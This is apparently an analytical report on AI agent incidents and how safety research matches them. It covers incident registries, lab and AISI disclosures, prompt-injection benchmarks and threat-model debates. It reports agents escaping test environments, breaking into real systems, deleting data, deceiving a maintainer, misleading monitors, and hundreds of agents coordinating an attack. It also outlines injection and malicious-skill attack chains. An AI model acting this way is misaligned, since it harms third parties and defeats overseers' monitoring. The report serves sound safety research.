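Accidents cause most of the harm when the machines are included, but attacks do when they are excluded. A group studying agents that write code or handle email should use the second column, because a vehicle's failure to recognise an obstacle has little in common with a coding agent's decision to run a command. Even in that column, the data do not clearly show that attacks cause more of the harm. AIR is not a random sample, but even if its 81 harms were one, the 95% confidence interval for the no-adversary share would run from 32% to 53%, which includes 50%.

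In the same data, realised harm is more common in records of fully autonomous agents than in those of assistants, mostly because the events became public in different ways. Among the records where a generative system acted, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants, which act while a person is using them, and 54% for fully autonomous agents. Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records, but only 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. Among only attacks in the wild and no-adversary failures, the shares are 86% (6 of 7) for assistants and 91% (30 of 33) for fully autonomous agents. Greater autonomy may still increase the risk, but testing this with AIR would require data on how much people use each kind of agent.

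### Dependence on a few sources

Embrace The Red, an independent research site, supplied 75 of the 336 records where a generative system acted, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Realised harm occurred in 24% of all 336 records and in 31% of those from other sources. The ten largest sources together supplied just over half the records, and excluding all ten raises the share with realised harm to 40%.

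The ordinary confidence interval around the 24% is 20% to 29%, but it treats records from the same source as independent. Kumar and colleagues also drew 10,000 random samples that kept or dropped all of a source's records together, which widened the interval to 15% to 38%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since records from different sites can come from the same research team or attack campaign.

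Embrace The Red contributed no realised harm, so removing it leaves the share of harms with no adversary at 42%. Removing all ten sources eliminates 14 of the 81 harms, but the published totals don't show how many of those 14 had no adversary. If all of them did, the no-adversary share would fall to 30% (20 of 67), and if none did, it would rise to 51% (34 of 67). The data therefore provide only weak support for a research agenda that depends on accidents being much more or much less common than attacks.

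Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest. Their employer sells security products for agents, so it benefits if agents appear dangerous, and they acknowledge that this is relevant to how they collected and labelled events. The labels don't obviously exaggerate the danger, since the researchers classed EchoLeak as a demonstration and found realised harm in only five of the 285 records that came from disclosures and research. The selection of events is harder to check, because a reader can't see what the researchers never searched for. They prepared the records and analysis code for release, so another group could relabel a sample or search for missing events. A planned correction process independent of the employer was not yet running when they froze the data.

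### What laboratories and institutes disclosed

OpenAI made a security disclosure on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic followed on 30 July with three cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had targeted real people during one of its tests. Meta later disclosed a case too, according to Scientific American.

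The organisations defined an episode very differently. Mills reported the broadest figure, tens of thousands of cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. That figure includes failed attempts, and some of the episodes come from tests in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave.

The total therefore depends heavily on how much testing the companies do. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave its secure test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Mills's sources said the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce an alarming total.

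Anthropic's October report gives examples of four categories of incident from tests and internal use. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and described the cases as much less severe than those it had disclosed in July and September. Few if any of them would belong in a count of harmed parties.

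OpenAI's definition is broader still in one respect. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had used public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. It found no access to accounts or private information and no changes to the regulator's systems (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, Associated Press). OpenAI said that notifying an organisation did not mean there had been a security incident, so counting its notifications would exaggerate the number of incidents.

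AISI's *Incident Report* gives enough detail to show how much an incident count depends on the unit of counting. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived its maintainer. These events could be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Under AIR's rules they would probably be a single record.

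AISI's figures also include the number of runs. Agents went beyond the test in 8% of all runs, including nine of 43 (21%) with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of 35 (3%) with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's July search found six runs in roughly 141,000, or about one in 23,500. The two rates can't be compared directly, although Anthropic's is almost 2,000 times lower than AISI's overall rate. AISI set one difficult challenge and deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic searched many kinds of cybersecurity test in which its model might have reached the internet, and reported only the most serious cases.

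A further choice is whether to count episodes in which the model's written reasoning described its targets as simulated. In October, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which describes experiments that recreated the July test. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating real people as part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Excluding these episodes would make the count depend on the model's unreliable explanation.

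### Who noticed, and how late

AISI's agents were active from 25 to 28 July. The institute's general security monitoring then flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Detection therefore took at most about three days. The team running the test had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour.

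Anthropic took much longer in one case. Its July search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found them only in August, while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe.

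Finding all four is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew about the four when it ran the search, so they were an easier test than unknown cases would have been.

OpenAI's disclosures drew on outside findings as well as its own review. Transluce, a research laboratory, found public traces of agents that appeared to come from OpenAI, including a failed attempt to break into a US Department of Education website. It also found activity aimed at other federal and state websites, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. The Department of Education said it had found no evidence of impact.

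These delays came from different setups. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their test environment, Anthropic's and Meta's tests were accidentally connected to the internet, and AISI had deliberately allowed access. Martin thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Without monitoring, incidents can go unnoticed, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to the number that occurred.

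### How many episodes caused harm

Anthropic's four cases from the cybersecurity tests clearly belong in a count of realised harm. In each, a model gained unauthorised access to someone else's systems. In one case, the model copied a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. The four cases involved seven test runs, because four of the runs attacked the same company.

The AISI case is less clear, and careful people could disagree about whether it involved realised harm. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted, and the maintainer refused the harmful code. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the agents' actions as having affected real people and organisations. Both statements can be true if deceiving someone and wasting their time is an effect but not a harm.

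For the rest, including the cases in Anthropic's October report, the known harm is mostly small. But OpenAI's agents exposed 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that in its most severe case, hundreds of agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators were still working through the tens of thousands of episodes in Mills's report, so some with no known victim could turn out to have had one.

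If AIR's curators added 20,000 of these episodes as separate records, and none had caused harm, the overall share with realised harm would drop from 38% to 0.9%. If they instead recorded the episodes as a few dozen campaigns, the share would hardly change. A research group should therefore keep the laboratories' episodes apart from AIR's records and calculate any harm share separately for each source.

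### Which way operator reports are biased

Embarrassment leads operators to report fewer incidents. It also distorts comparisons, because companies that search thoroughly and publish what they find seem to have more failures than companies that don't search or don't publish. Anthropic appears so often in the record of autumn 2026 partly because it searched 481 million transcripts and published the results.

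Liability also lowers the count, especially of harmful events. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues that it is a major reason companies don't share incidents. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, which was meant to draw on shared corporate records, but companies have mostly not shared them. A person who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and a company's written account of that harm may be the evidence they need. Many companies instead keep user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information but aren't labelled as incidents. McGregor doesn't estimate how many incidents companies withhold, but they have a clear incentive to do so, especially after a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction in March 2026.

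Companies can publish harmless failures more safely than harmful ones, because a harmless failure gives a claimant little to sue over. News coverage instead favors harmful failures. Suppose agents cause 100 harmful and 900 harmless failures in a year, so 10% are harmful. If companies disclose 10% of the harmful failures and 30% of the harmless ones, their reports will contain 10 harmful and 270 harmless failures, so about 4% will be harmful. If journalists find 20 harmful failures and one harmless one, about 95% of the failures they find will be harmful. These numbers are invented, but they show how laboratories' disclosures and AIR's no-adversary records could both be accurate and still give such different impressions.

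Undetected events also lower the count, particularly for failures that leave no obvious damage. A slightly wrong entry in a customer's record, for example, is less likely to be noticed than a missing database. Automated monitoring doesn't fully solve this. When Anthropic tested several of its newer monitors on its three main cases, one type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. If other monitors can be misled in the same way, the uncounted cases may include some of the most worrying ones.

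Blaming the model for poor permissions moves some incidents from access control to model behaviour without changing the total. Recording the Replit deletion only under agent disobedience, and not also under a shared database, would make research on obedience look more urgent and research on permissions less so. AIR can't help correct this, because none of its 487 records includes the agent's level of tool access.

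AISI divides the blame more carefully. It reports that faulty task instructions led the agent in some runs to believe it could not finish without going beyond the test, and that nobody had told the agent not to target people. But agents sometimes behaved the same way even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly. Better instructions would probably have prevented only some of the episodes.

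A company that both builds and runs a model may have the opposite incentive, to blame the setup. In July Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to operational failures, because a faulty setup had connected the tests to the internet and the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By 9 September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models had acted recklessly. Anthropic said that, to publish quickly, it had relied too much on the models' explanations. Anyone who sorted the cases by cause in August would have had to reclassify them six weeks after the first report.

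Some factors raise the number of reported incidents. A wide search with a low threshold turns up many minor episodes, and a disclosure by one company can prompt others to look through old records. The January break-in became known in August, so a chart based on disclosure dates would include it in a summer surge. Researchers should use the date of the event where they can, and state how much material each organisation searched.

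The organisations are also changing the conditions that produced these episodes. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI is adding tighter network controls. An agent without web access can't submit a form on a government website, so the number of such episodes in tests should fall in 2027 even if the models do not improve. A laboratory could check whether the models have improved by running old and new ones on the same tasks in a closed copy of the web and comparing how often each goes beyond its instructions.

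## Comparing agent-safety research with the incident record

Agent incidents provide data on harm, but a comparison also needs data on research. On the research side, the first studies covered AI in general because few agent incidents had been recorded. Later studies cover agents but mostly count attacks and tests rather than harm.

### Papers, incidents and bug reports

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) comes closest to comparing each AI risk's share of research with its share of harm. It examines what security researchers publish on, which incidents become public, and which flaws 264 vendors of AI products invite outsiders to report. The vendors were taken from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner.

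To assess harm, the study started with 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database, up to December 2024, and kept the roughly 320 that involved 47 of its vendors. To assess research, it used papers on AI security and safety from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. More than half of the papers were about adversarial examples, poisoning (tampering with training data) or model extraction (copying a model by querying it repeatedly). Among the incidents, 47% involved toxic content or false information.

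The paper's figures don't all agree. It gives both 359 and 260 as the number of conference papers, because the team dropped 99 on subjects such as using AI to detect attacks. A third figure, 146, counts survey articles from a separate search, which the team used to build its categories. The incident total is sometimes 320 and sometimes 319. These differences don't matter much, but it is harder to explain why the paper attributes 47% of incidents to toxic content and false information. These are subcategories of discrimination and toxicity (26%) and misinformation (15%), which add up to 41%, so they shouldn't reach 47% unless some incidents have several labels. The 41% figure, which the paper uses in its recommendations, is safer.

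The mismatch is large either way. Model theft and adversarial examples made up less than 10% of incidents. If that share also includes poisoning, the three types of attack account for over half the papers but less than 10% of incidents, so the total mismatch D is at least 0.4.

Much of this gap comes from where the team looked. Security conferences focus largely on attackers, and researchers who work on toxic or false output often publish elsewhere. The incident database relies heavily on the press, which favours harms that people can see. Reporters are likely to cover a chatbot's false statement about a politician, but a company may quietly fix a security flaw or never learn that someone copied its model. The two samples would therefore differ even if AI researchers as a whole had divided their effort perfectly.

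About 40% of the 264 vendors offer rewards for bug reports, but only 48 mention AI flaws in their policies. Among the policies that mention each type of flaw, all nine accept reports of unauthorised access to data, nine of ten accept model extraction, and ten of 14 accept prompt injection. Only three of 11 accept jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules, and one of seven accepts hallucinations, which are false statements generated by a model. Researchers who want a reward therefore have good reason to look for technical attacks.

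Some of the vendors' reasons for refusing reports fit chatbots better than agents. Google, for instance, excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session, but an agent that can send email or change shared files can harm other people from within that session. Accidents such as the Replit deletion don't clearly fit these policies either, since most of the policies are for reporting flaws that somebody could exploit. Yet a quarter of the incidents that Piao and colleagues counted fall under safety failures and limitations of AI systems.

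### Where the 4% comes from

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI companies study the problems that arise when people use their products. The researchers collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors from five companies and six US universities, and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They report that only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

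The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers. The researchers credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) matched a keyword for a high-stakes area, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%).

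High-stakes areas account for 5.6% of all generative AI papers, but their share of safety papers is almost three times as high, at roughly 16%. Applying the published percentage of safety research in each high-stakes area gives about 114 of the 693 safety papers from companies and universities combined. The 16% is an estimate because a few papers fall into two areas.

The keywords are also rough. For medicine, they covered hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, so a paper that mentioned only patients would not count. For finance, a paper counted if it contained the word "financial", and only 18% of the finance papers turned out to be safety research.

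Strauss and colleagues sorted the safety papers by subject, first searching titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation". An OpenAI model then checked the matches and gave each remaining paper one of eight labels. Strauss and colleagues do not report how often a human reader would agree with the model's labels.

Two features of the labels push the result towards the paper's conclusion that companies concentrate on pre-release work. The label for alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend, has "pre-deployment" in its name, so a study of a released model that learned to game its training would count as pre-deployment work. Each paper also gets only one label, so several papers on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, went under alignment instead of risks after release. The researchers noticed this and counted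 those papers separately by keyword.

The same rule affects the count of agent-safety papers. One of the eight labels was for agent safety, and the researchers found very little corporate work under it, but a paper that introduced a test for agents could just as well have gone under testing and evaluation. The data also end in March 2025, before the Replit deletion and EchoLeak became public, so they describe an early period.

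Strauss and colleagues attribute much of the gap to commercial incentives and a focus on existential risk. Their figures only partly fit the commercial explanation. Companies have less reason than universities to publicise faults in commercial AI products, yet about 1.6% of company papers were on accuracy problems such as hallucinations and coding errors, twice the universities' share. Only 6% of university papers were in the high-stakes areas, even though universities have no such products to protect. A shortage of data may explain the universities' figure better, since the companies hold the logs of what their systems do in use. The study doesn't show how large the gap should be, because the researchers chose the high-stakes areas from lawsuits and known concerns and did not count the harm in each.

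### How much access attackers have

Researchers can study the right kind of attack and still assume an unrealistic attacker. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compared the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks in AI security research with how 271 industry practitioners used AI. All six threat models applied in practice, but the research often assumed that attackers had information they would rarely have in a real setting. Applying in practice means only that a threat model's conditions occur somewhere, which is much weaker evidence than a recorded attack.

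That survey describes AI security before agents were common. Research on agents has since moved towards attackers with less access, judging by a list of 22 experimental studies in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026). The list records what each study assumed. A white-box attacker can see or alter the inside of the model, a black-box attacker can only interact with it from outside, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Sorting the 22 studies by year gives:

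| Year of study | White-box | Grey-box or mixed | Black-box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2025 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The sample is small and includes only studies that released code, data or other materials. Still, half of the early studies assumed a white-box attacker, and none of the 2026 studies did.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) reviews 34 studies of AI systems that search the web and write answers or reports from what they find. In 23 of the studies, the attacker could publish web pages but could not edit other people's pages or control the search results. None of the 34 studies covered an attacker who controlled the search service or another tool the agent depends on. Criminals have attacked ordinary computer systems by compromising their suppliers, so researchers who try to exclude unrealistically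 powerful attackers can also leave out some realistic ones.

Tests can also give a black-box attacker an advantage. Many begin with the attacker's text already in the agent's input, but in practice the attacker would first have to get the agent to find and read it.

### What a test suite leaves out

Comparing a test suite with incident records avoids some of the problems of counting papers. A suite has a fixed list of cases, so anyone can check which kinds of recorded failure it includes. Kumar and colleagues did this for InjecAgent, a set of prompt injection tests from 2024, using the categories of their registry, AIR.

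1. **Work out how the cases are built.** InjecAgent has 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use, such as one for reading email, and 62 attacks. It combines every tool with every attack, which gives 17 × 62 = 1,054 cases. In each case, the tool returns a result that contains the attacker's instruction, and the test is whether the agent follows it.
2. **Match the tools to kinds of deployment.** AIR has 12, including coding agents, browser agents, memory stores and systems of several agents. The auditors matched 434 cases to office assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. Since each tool has 62 cases, that is seven tools, seven tools and three tools. The other nine kinds have no cases.
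3. **Record what sets off each failure.** In all 1,054 cases it is an instruction planted by an attacker.
4. **Look for recorded failures with no matching case.** AIR contains 92 no-adversary failures, and InjecAgent tests none of them.

The fourth step gives the stronger result because it depends on whether a case contains an attacker's instruction, which is a matter of fact. The figure of 3 out of 12 depends on the auditors' judgement about which product each tool resembles. InjecAgent runs all its tools in one generic test program, which AIR would class as an agent framework, so a literal reading gives 1 out of 12. The 12 kinds also differ in importance, and one of them is "other", so covering three does not mean covering a quarter of the risk.

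InjecAgent is designed to test prompt injection, so leaving out accidents is not a flaw, but a good score is not evidence that an agent is safe in general. The number of cases can also make its coverage look broader than it is. Its 1,054 cases are combinations of 17 tools and 62 attacks, so adding another 62 attacks would double the total without testing any accidents.

Kumar and colleagues suggest covering accidents by varying the workload, the system's state, the agent's permissions and the recovery options, without including any text from an attacker. A test based on the Replit deletion could ask an agent to fix a small bug during a freeze, show it a database that looks empty, and give it permission to delete data. The scorer would check whether the data survived. Repeating the test without that permission would show how often the agent attempts a deletion that the system blocks. Near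 misses of this kind rarely become public.

Newer suites are much broader but can have the same gap. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes more than 50 simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks. The attacks can arrive through the user's request, a tool, a skill (a reusable set of instructions for an agent) or the agent's surroundings, such as an email. On a rough mapping from this description, DTap covers at least six of AIR's 12 kinds of deployment: office assistants, coding agents, browser agents, agents that operate a whole computer, skills, and the servers that connect agents to tools.

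Like InjecAgent, DTap covers only harm that an attacker triggers. In one of its two threat models, an outsider plants instructions while an innocent user works with the agent. In the other, the user is the attacker. Neither covers an agent that causes harm while doing a legitimate task for an honest user.

In one of DTap's examples, an attacker plants a destructive command in a skill, alters a tool so that it will call the skill, and sends an email containing the word that triggers the chain. The agent then deletes the user's personal files. The outcome resembles the Replit agent's deletion of Jason Lemkin's data, which happened without any planted text. A defence that caught every planted instruction would score perfectly on the DTap task but would not have prevented the Replit deletion.

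The remaining 2,806 tasks in DTap are harmless requests, used to measure whether an agent is still useful. They might be an easy place to start testing for accidents. DTap already checks the state of its simulated systems after an attack, so its developers could also check whether an agent deleted or exposed anything while completing a harmless request.

Among the 11 benchmarks that Baek and colleagues compare, SafeAgentBench comes closest to testing accidents. It has 750 tasks in which poor planning by a simulated physical agent could cause a hazard. But it scores agents partly on whether they refuse, so it seems to test both how well they recognise dangerous requests and how carefully they carry out safe ones. It also has little to do with databases or email.

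### Which threats researchers test

Three surveys from autumn 2026 describe research on attacks against agents. Their rules for including a study largely determine how much they can show about accidents:

| Survey | What it counts | Required for inclusion | No-adversary failures | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 34 studies | A threat model or security goal | 1 study | In 14 of 34 studies |
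| Baek and colleagues | 22 studies | A concrete attack and public materials | Excluded | In 7 of 22 studies |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 284 attacks from 98 sources | An attack on an agent system, in enough technical detail | Excluded | For 278 of 660 pairs of attack and defence |

The last row comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), which explicitly leaves out ordinary model errors and sorts attacks by how they work. Attacks through tools were the largest group (70, or 25%), followed by prompt injection (57, or 20%) and malicious skills and other supplied components (51, or 18%). Only 11 attacks (4%) manipulated an agent's goals or planning.

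The order changes if we count papers instead of attacks. Prompt injection appears in 38 of the 98 sources and attacks through tools in 21. The attack count also depends on how similar two attacks must be to count as one. Two people went through the sources separately and recorded 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks were on both lists. The team then resolved the differences and arrived at 284. Because the two lists differed so much, a lead of 13 attacks is weak evidence that researchers pay more attention to tools than to prompt injection.

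Most research on defences focuses on stopping attacks before they succeed. Of the 452 defences that Truong-Le and colleagues found, 247 were meant to prevent an attack and 141 to detect one. Fourteen were for repairing a compromised system and two for wider recovery, such as revoking access or notifying those affected. This shortage of research on recovery also matters for accidents, because recovery is useful whether or not there was an attacker. At Replit, for example, a rollback reversed most of the damage.

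Researchers had tested fewer than half of the pairs of attack and defence, and the defence provided strong protection in only 32 of the 278 pairs tested. These counts cover published work, so they don't measure how well companies' own defences perform.

Most tests also use simple setups. Sixteen of the 22 studies that Baek and colleagues listed tested a single agent, as did ten of the 11 benchmarks. Baek and colleagues found less work on attacks that persist from one session to the next and on failures of human oversight. They warn that these findings describe their selection, which excluded studies without public materials, and may not hold for the whole field.

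Few studies of web-searching systems used live systems. Luo and colleagues class 19 of their 34 studies as simulated. Another four inserted controlled material into real search results, and 11 used the real web. But none of the 34 poisoned a commercial research agent's sources and traced the effect to the finished report, partly because doing so could mislead real users. AI companies could avoid this risk by allowing tests on systems that no other customers are using, as Google and Amazon did for the *Rain* attack.

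Studies also define a successful attack differently. Baek and colleagues distinguish attacks that change a model's answer, attacks that change what the agent decides to do, and attacks that cause a verified change in an outside system. Only the last kind resembles a recorded harm, and even then the outside system is usually simulated. A 50% success rate in one study may therefore reflect much milder effects than the same rate in another.

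### Why nobody can yet calculate the mismatch for agents

One of the 34 studies (3%) in the review by Luo and colleagues has no adversary. In AIR, no-adversary failures account for 42% of the realised harm in which a generative agent acted. Dividing the first share by the second would give a ratio of 0.07 and make accidents appear to be one of the most neglected subjects in this report.

The ratio is not a useful measure of how neglected accidents are. The review looked for security research, so it was likely to find few studies of accidents. It also covers systems that search the web, while AIR covers many kinds of agent. Its one study without an adversary is about made-up references, which have little in common with a deleted database. The survey by Truong-Le and colleagues would give a ratio of zero, but only because it excluded accidents. Research on preventing accidents may be in papers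 on software testing, reliability or permission design, which none of these surveys searched for.

A fair count would start with all papers on agents, in any field, and record whether each one assumes an attacker. It would then compare the papers with harm from the same kinds of agent over a suitable period. This is manageable because AIR already labels incidents this way and Strauss and colleagues have shown how to collect thousands of papers, though someone would need to check the labels by hand.

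Even that comparison would not account for how much each kind of agent is used. In an invented example, coding agents cause 60 harmful accidents in 30 million sessions, and attackers cause 20 harms through email assistants in two million sessions. Accidents account for three times as many harms, but their rate is two per million sessions, compared with ten per million for attacks. If people used email assistants as much as coding agents and the rate stayed the same, attackers would cause 300 harms. A group that wants to reduce this year's harm should look at the counts, while one planning for wider use of email assistants needs the rates. None of these studies has the data to calculate rates.

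The gap in the test suites is easier to act on because it can be identified without estimating rates. Agents have caused harm with no attacker involved, and neither InjecAgent nor DTap tests for that. A developer who relies on such suites has a reason to add accident tests now, whatever share of agent research is about accidents. These studies don't show how many researchers should move from studying attacks to studying accidents.

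## Weighing incidents against adversarial and speculative threat models

Adding accident tests to a suite takes little away from work on attacks. Moving researchers to accidents is a bigger tradeoff, because a team that spends a year on accidental deletions can't spend that year on prompt injection, or on models that might deliberately undermine the people running them. People who set research agendas tend to start from recorded harm, from what a capable attacker could do, or from severe harms that it would be too late to learn from once they happened.

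### Starting from recorded harm

Strauss and colleagues call lawsuits over AI products a useful guide to what safety researchers should study. Their examples include suits claiming that Character.AI's companion chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Only about 22 papers in their sample dealt with AI's influence on behaviour, and none covered addiction or attachment to a chatbot.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reports of AI agent incidents and kept 199 that met its criteria. Researchers had demonstrated 89 of these as attacks on real products, and 76 of those attacks were prompt injection. Another 72 incidents had caused harm in ordinary use; 62 of them involved no attacker, and only two were prompt injection.

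The 62 make up 86% of the harmful cases, about twice the 42% in AIR's data on generative agents. The two catalogues have different inclusion rules. Wang and colleagues excluded cases where the agent's owner was malicious and counted ten attack campaigns separately from the 72 harmful cases. Including those campaigns would lower the share to 76% (62 of 82). The share depends on what counts as an incident, but both catalogues contain far more accidental harm than one would expect from the research on attacks.

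The team also tested whether current models would repeat the mistakes by rebuilding 96 incidents offline, nearly all with control versions that lacked the suspected cause. In the rebuilt Replit case, running the software's tests wipes the live database, while in the control the tests use a temporary one. Agents built on five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. But some mistakes had disappeared. For example, none of the five models repeated a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer that a much weaker model still made.

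Incident data depends on which harms courts and newspapers choose to notice. Strauss and colleagues count nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers, so a group that ranked topics by lawsuits might put copyright above chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm. Researchers' threat models are selective too. According to *Owner-Harm* (2026), agent benchmarks had left out agents that harm the organisations deploying them, although real cases existed. In March 2026, for instance, a Meta agent posted to an internal forum without permission and exposed operational data for two hours.

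### Starting from a capable attacker

Attackers can choose the methods that work best, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to what they will achieve. In the rebuilt incidents, instructions planted by an attacker caused harm in 0% to 28% of sessions, depending on the model. Malicious components, such as a tool that changes after the user has approved it, caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions. A competent criminal would use the components, so a group that planned from attackers' options would study them early, even if few victims had reported them. However, the figures come from only 13 replications.

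*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to models that predict what an agent's commands will do. Earlier researchers had tested such models only in the average case.

Attackers can also move quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, generally expect AI to spread slowly through the economy because organisations take time to change. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that attackers don't have to wait for those changes. Defenders who wait until there are victims may therefore have little time to respond.

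The usual objection to adversarial threat models is that researchers invent attacks faster than criminals adopt them. Processor side-channel attacks have had no publicly known victim in eight years. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, prompt injection caused less harm than ordinary mistakes for all five models.

Part of that difference came from details missing in the original reports. Eleven replications needed a product feature that the reports had left out, such as an interface that loads images automatically, and eight of them produced the harm once the team restored it. Attackers also adapt, and defences that looked for particular wording failed against some rephrased attacks. The case for starting from attackers is therefore strongest where they already have the access they need and can profit from using it, and weaker where the attack is harder to carry out than buying a stolen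 password.

### Starting from harms that would come too late

Some harms might be so severe that nobody could use the first case to prevent a second. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, makes this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It compares sceptics about AI catastrophe with people who played down Covid-19 in early March 2020. The economist Tyler Cowen described two camps at the time. One extrapolated from the virus's growth in Wuhan, and the other thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because most of the world, most of the time, changes slowly. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on their best guess, because certainty might come too late.

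The group also argues that defending against a very capable model would take more than ordinary computer security, which assumes that attackers have limited resources and that defenders know which parts of their own system they can trust. Neither assumption would hold if such a model were working against its operator. Intelligence agencies face a similar problem, so they check the loyalty of their own staff as well as securing their buildings.

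Narayanan and Kapoor disagree in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, as a speculative risk. By this they mean a risk that might actually be zero, and that further research could settle. Their example is an asteroid that had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the question. They also expect any system that dangerously misreads its instructions to fail at minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones.

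The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of other risks are no more certain. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as non-speculative, yet the middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. Whether or not a risk is classed as speculative, uncertainty about its danger is no reason to treat it as safe.

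The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 partly supports each side. According to Wang and colleagues, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an improvised message board during a test, and 700 of them joined the attack. The failure did happen in testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it reached another company's systems before anyone stopped it, and an early failure is much less reassuring if the test itself can do the damage.

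Covid-19 is also a convenient example because that alarm turned out to be right. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. It says it wants people to combine expert judgement, risk-benefit analysis and common sense rather than act on every alarm. That is reasonable advice, but it doesn't establish how likely the catastrophe is or whether a given project would help.

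Narayanan and Kapoor demand stronger justification mainly when governments restrict people before any harm has occurred, which a research grant does not do. They describe research funding as an area where compromise between the camps is healthy, so they disagree less with the AI Futures Project about funding than about legislation.

### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

*Big bang, low bar* recounts how the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Strauss and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI companies' research.

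Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim on the public. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and UK, different groups read headlines about AI catastrophe, immediate harms, or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group rated as more likely than catastrophe.

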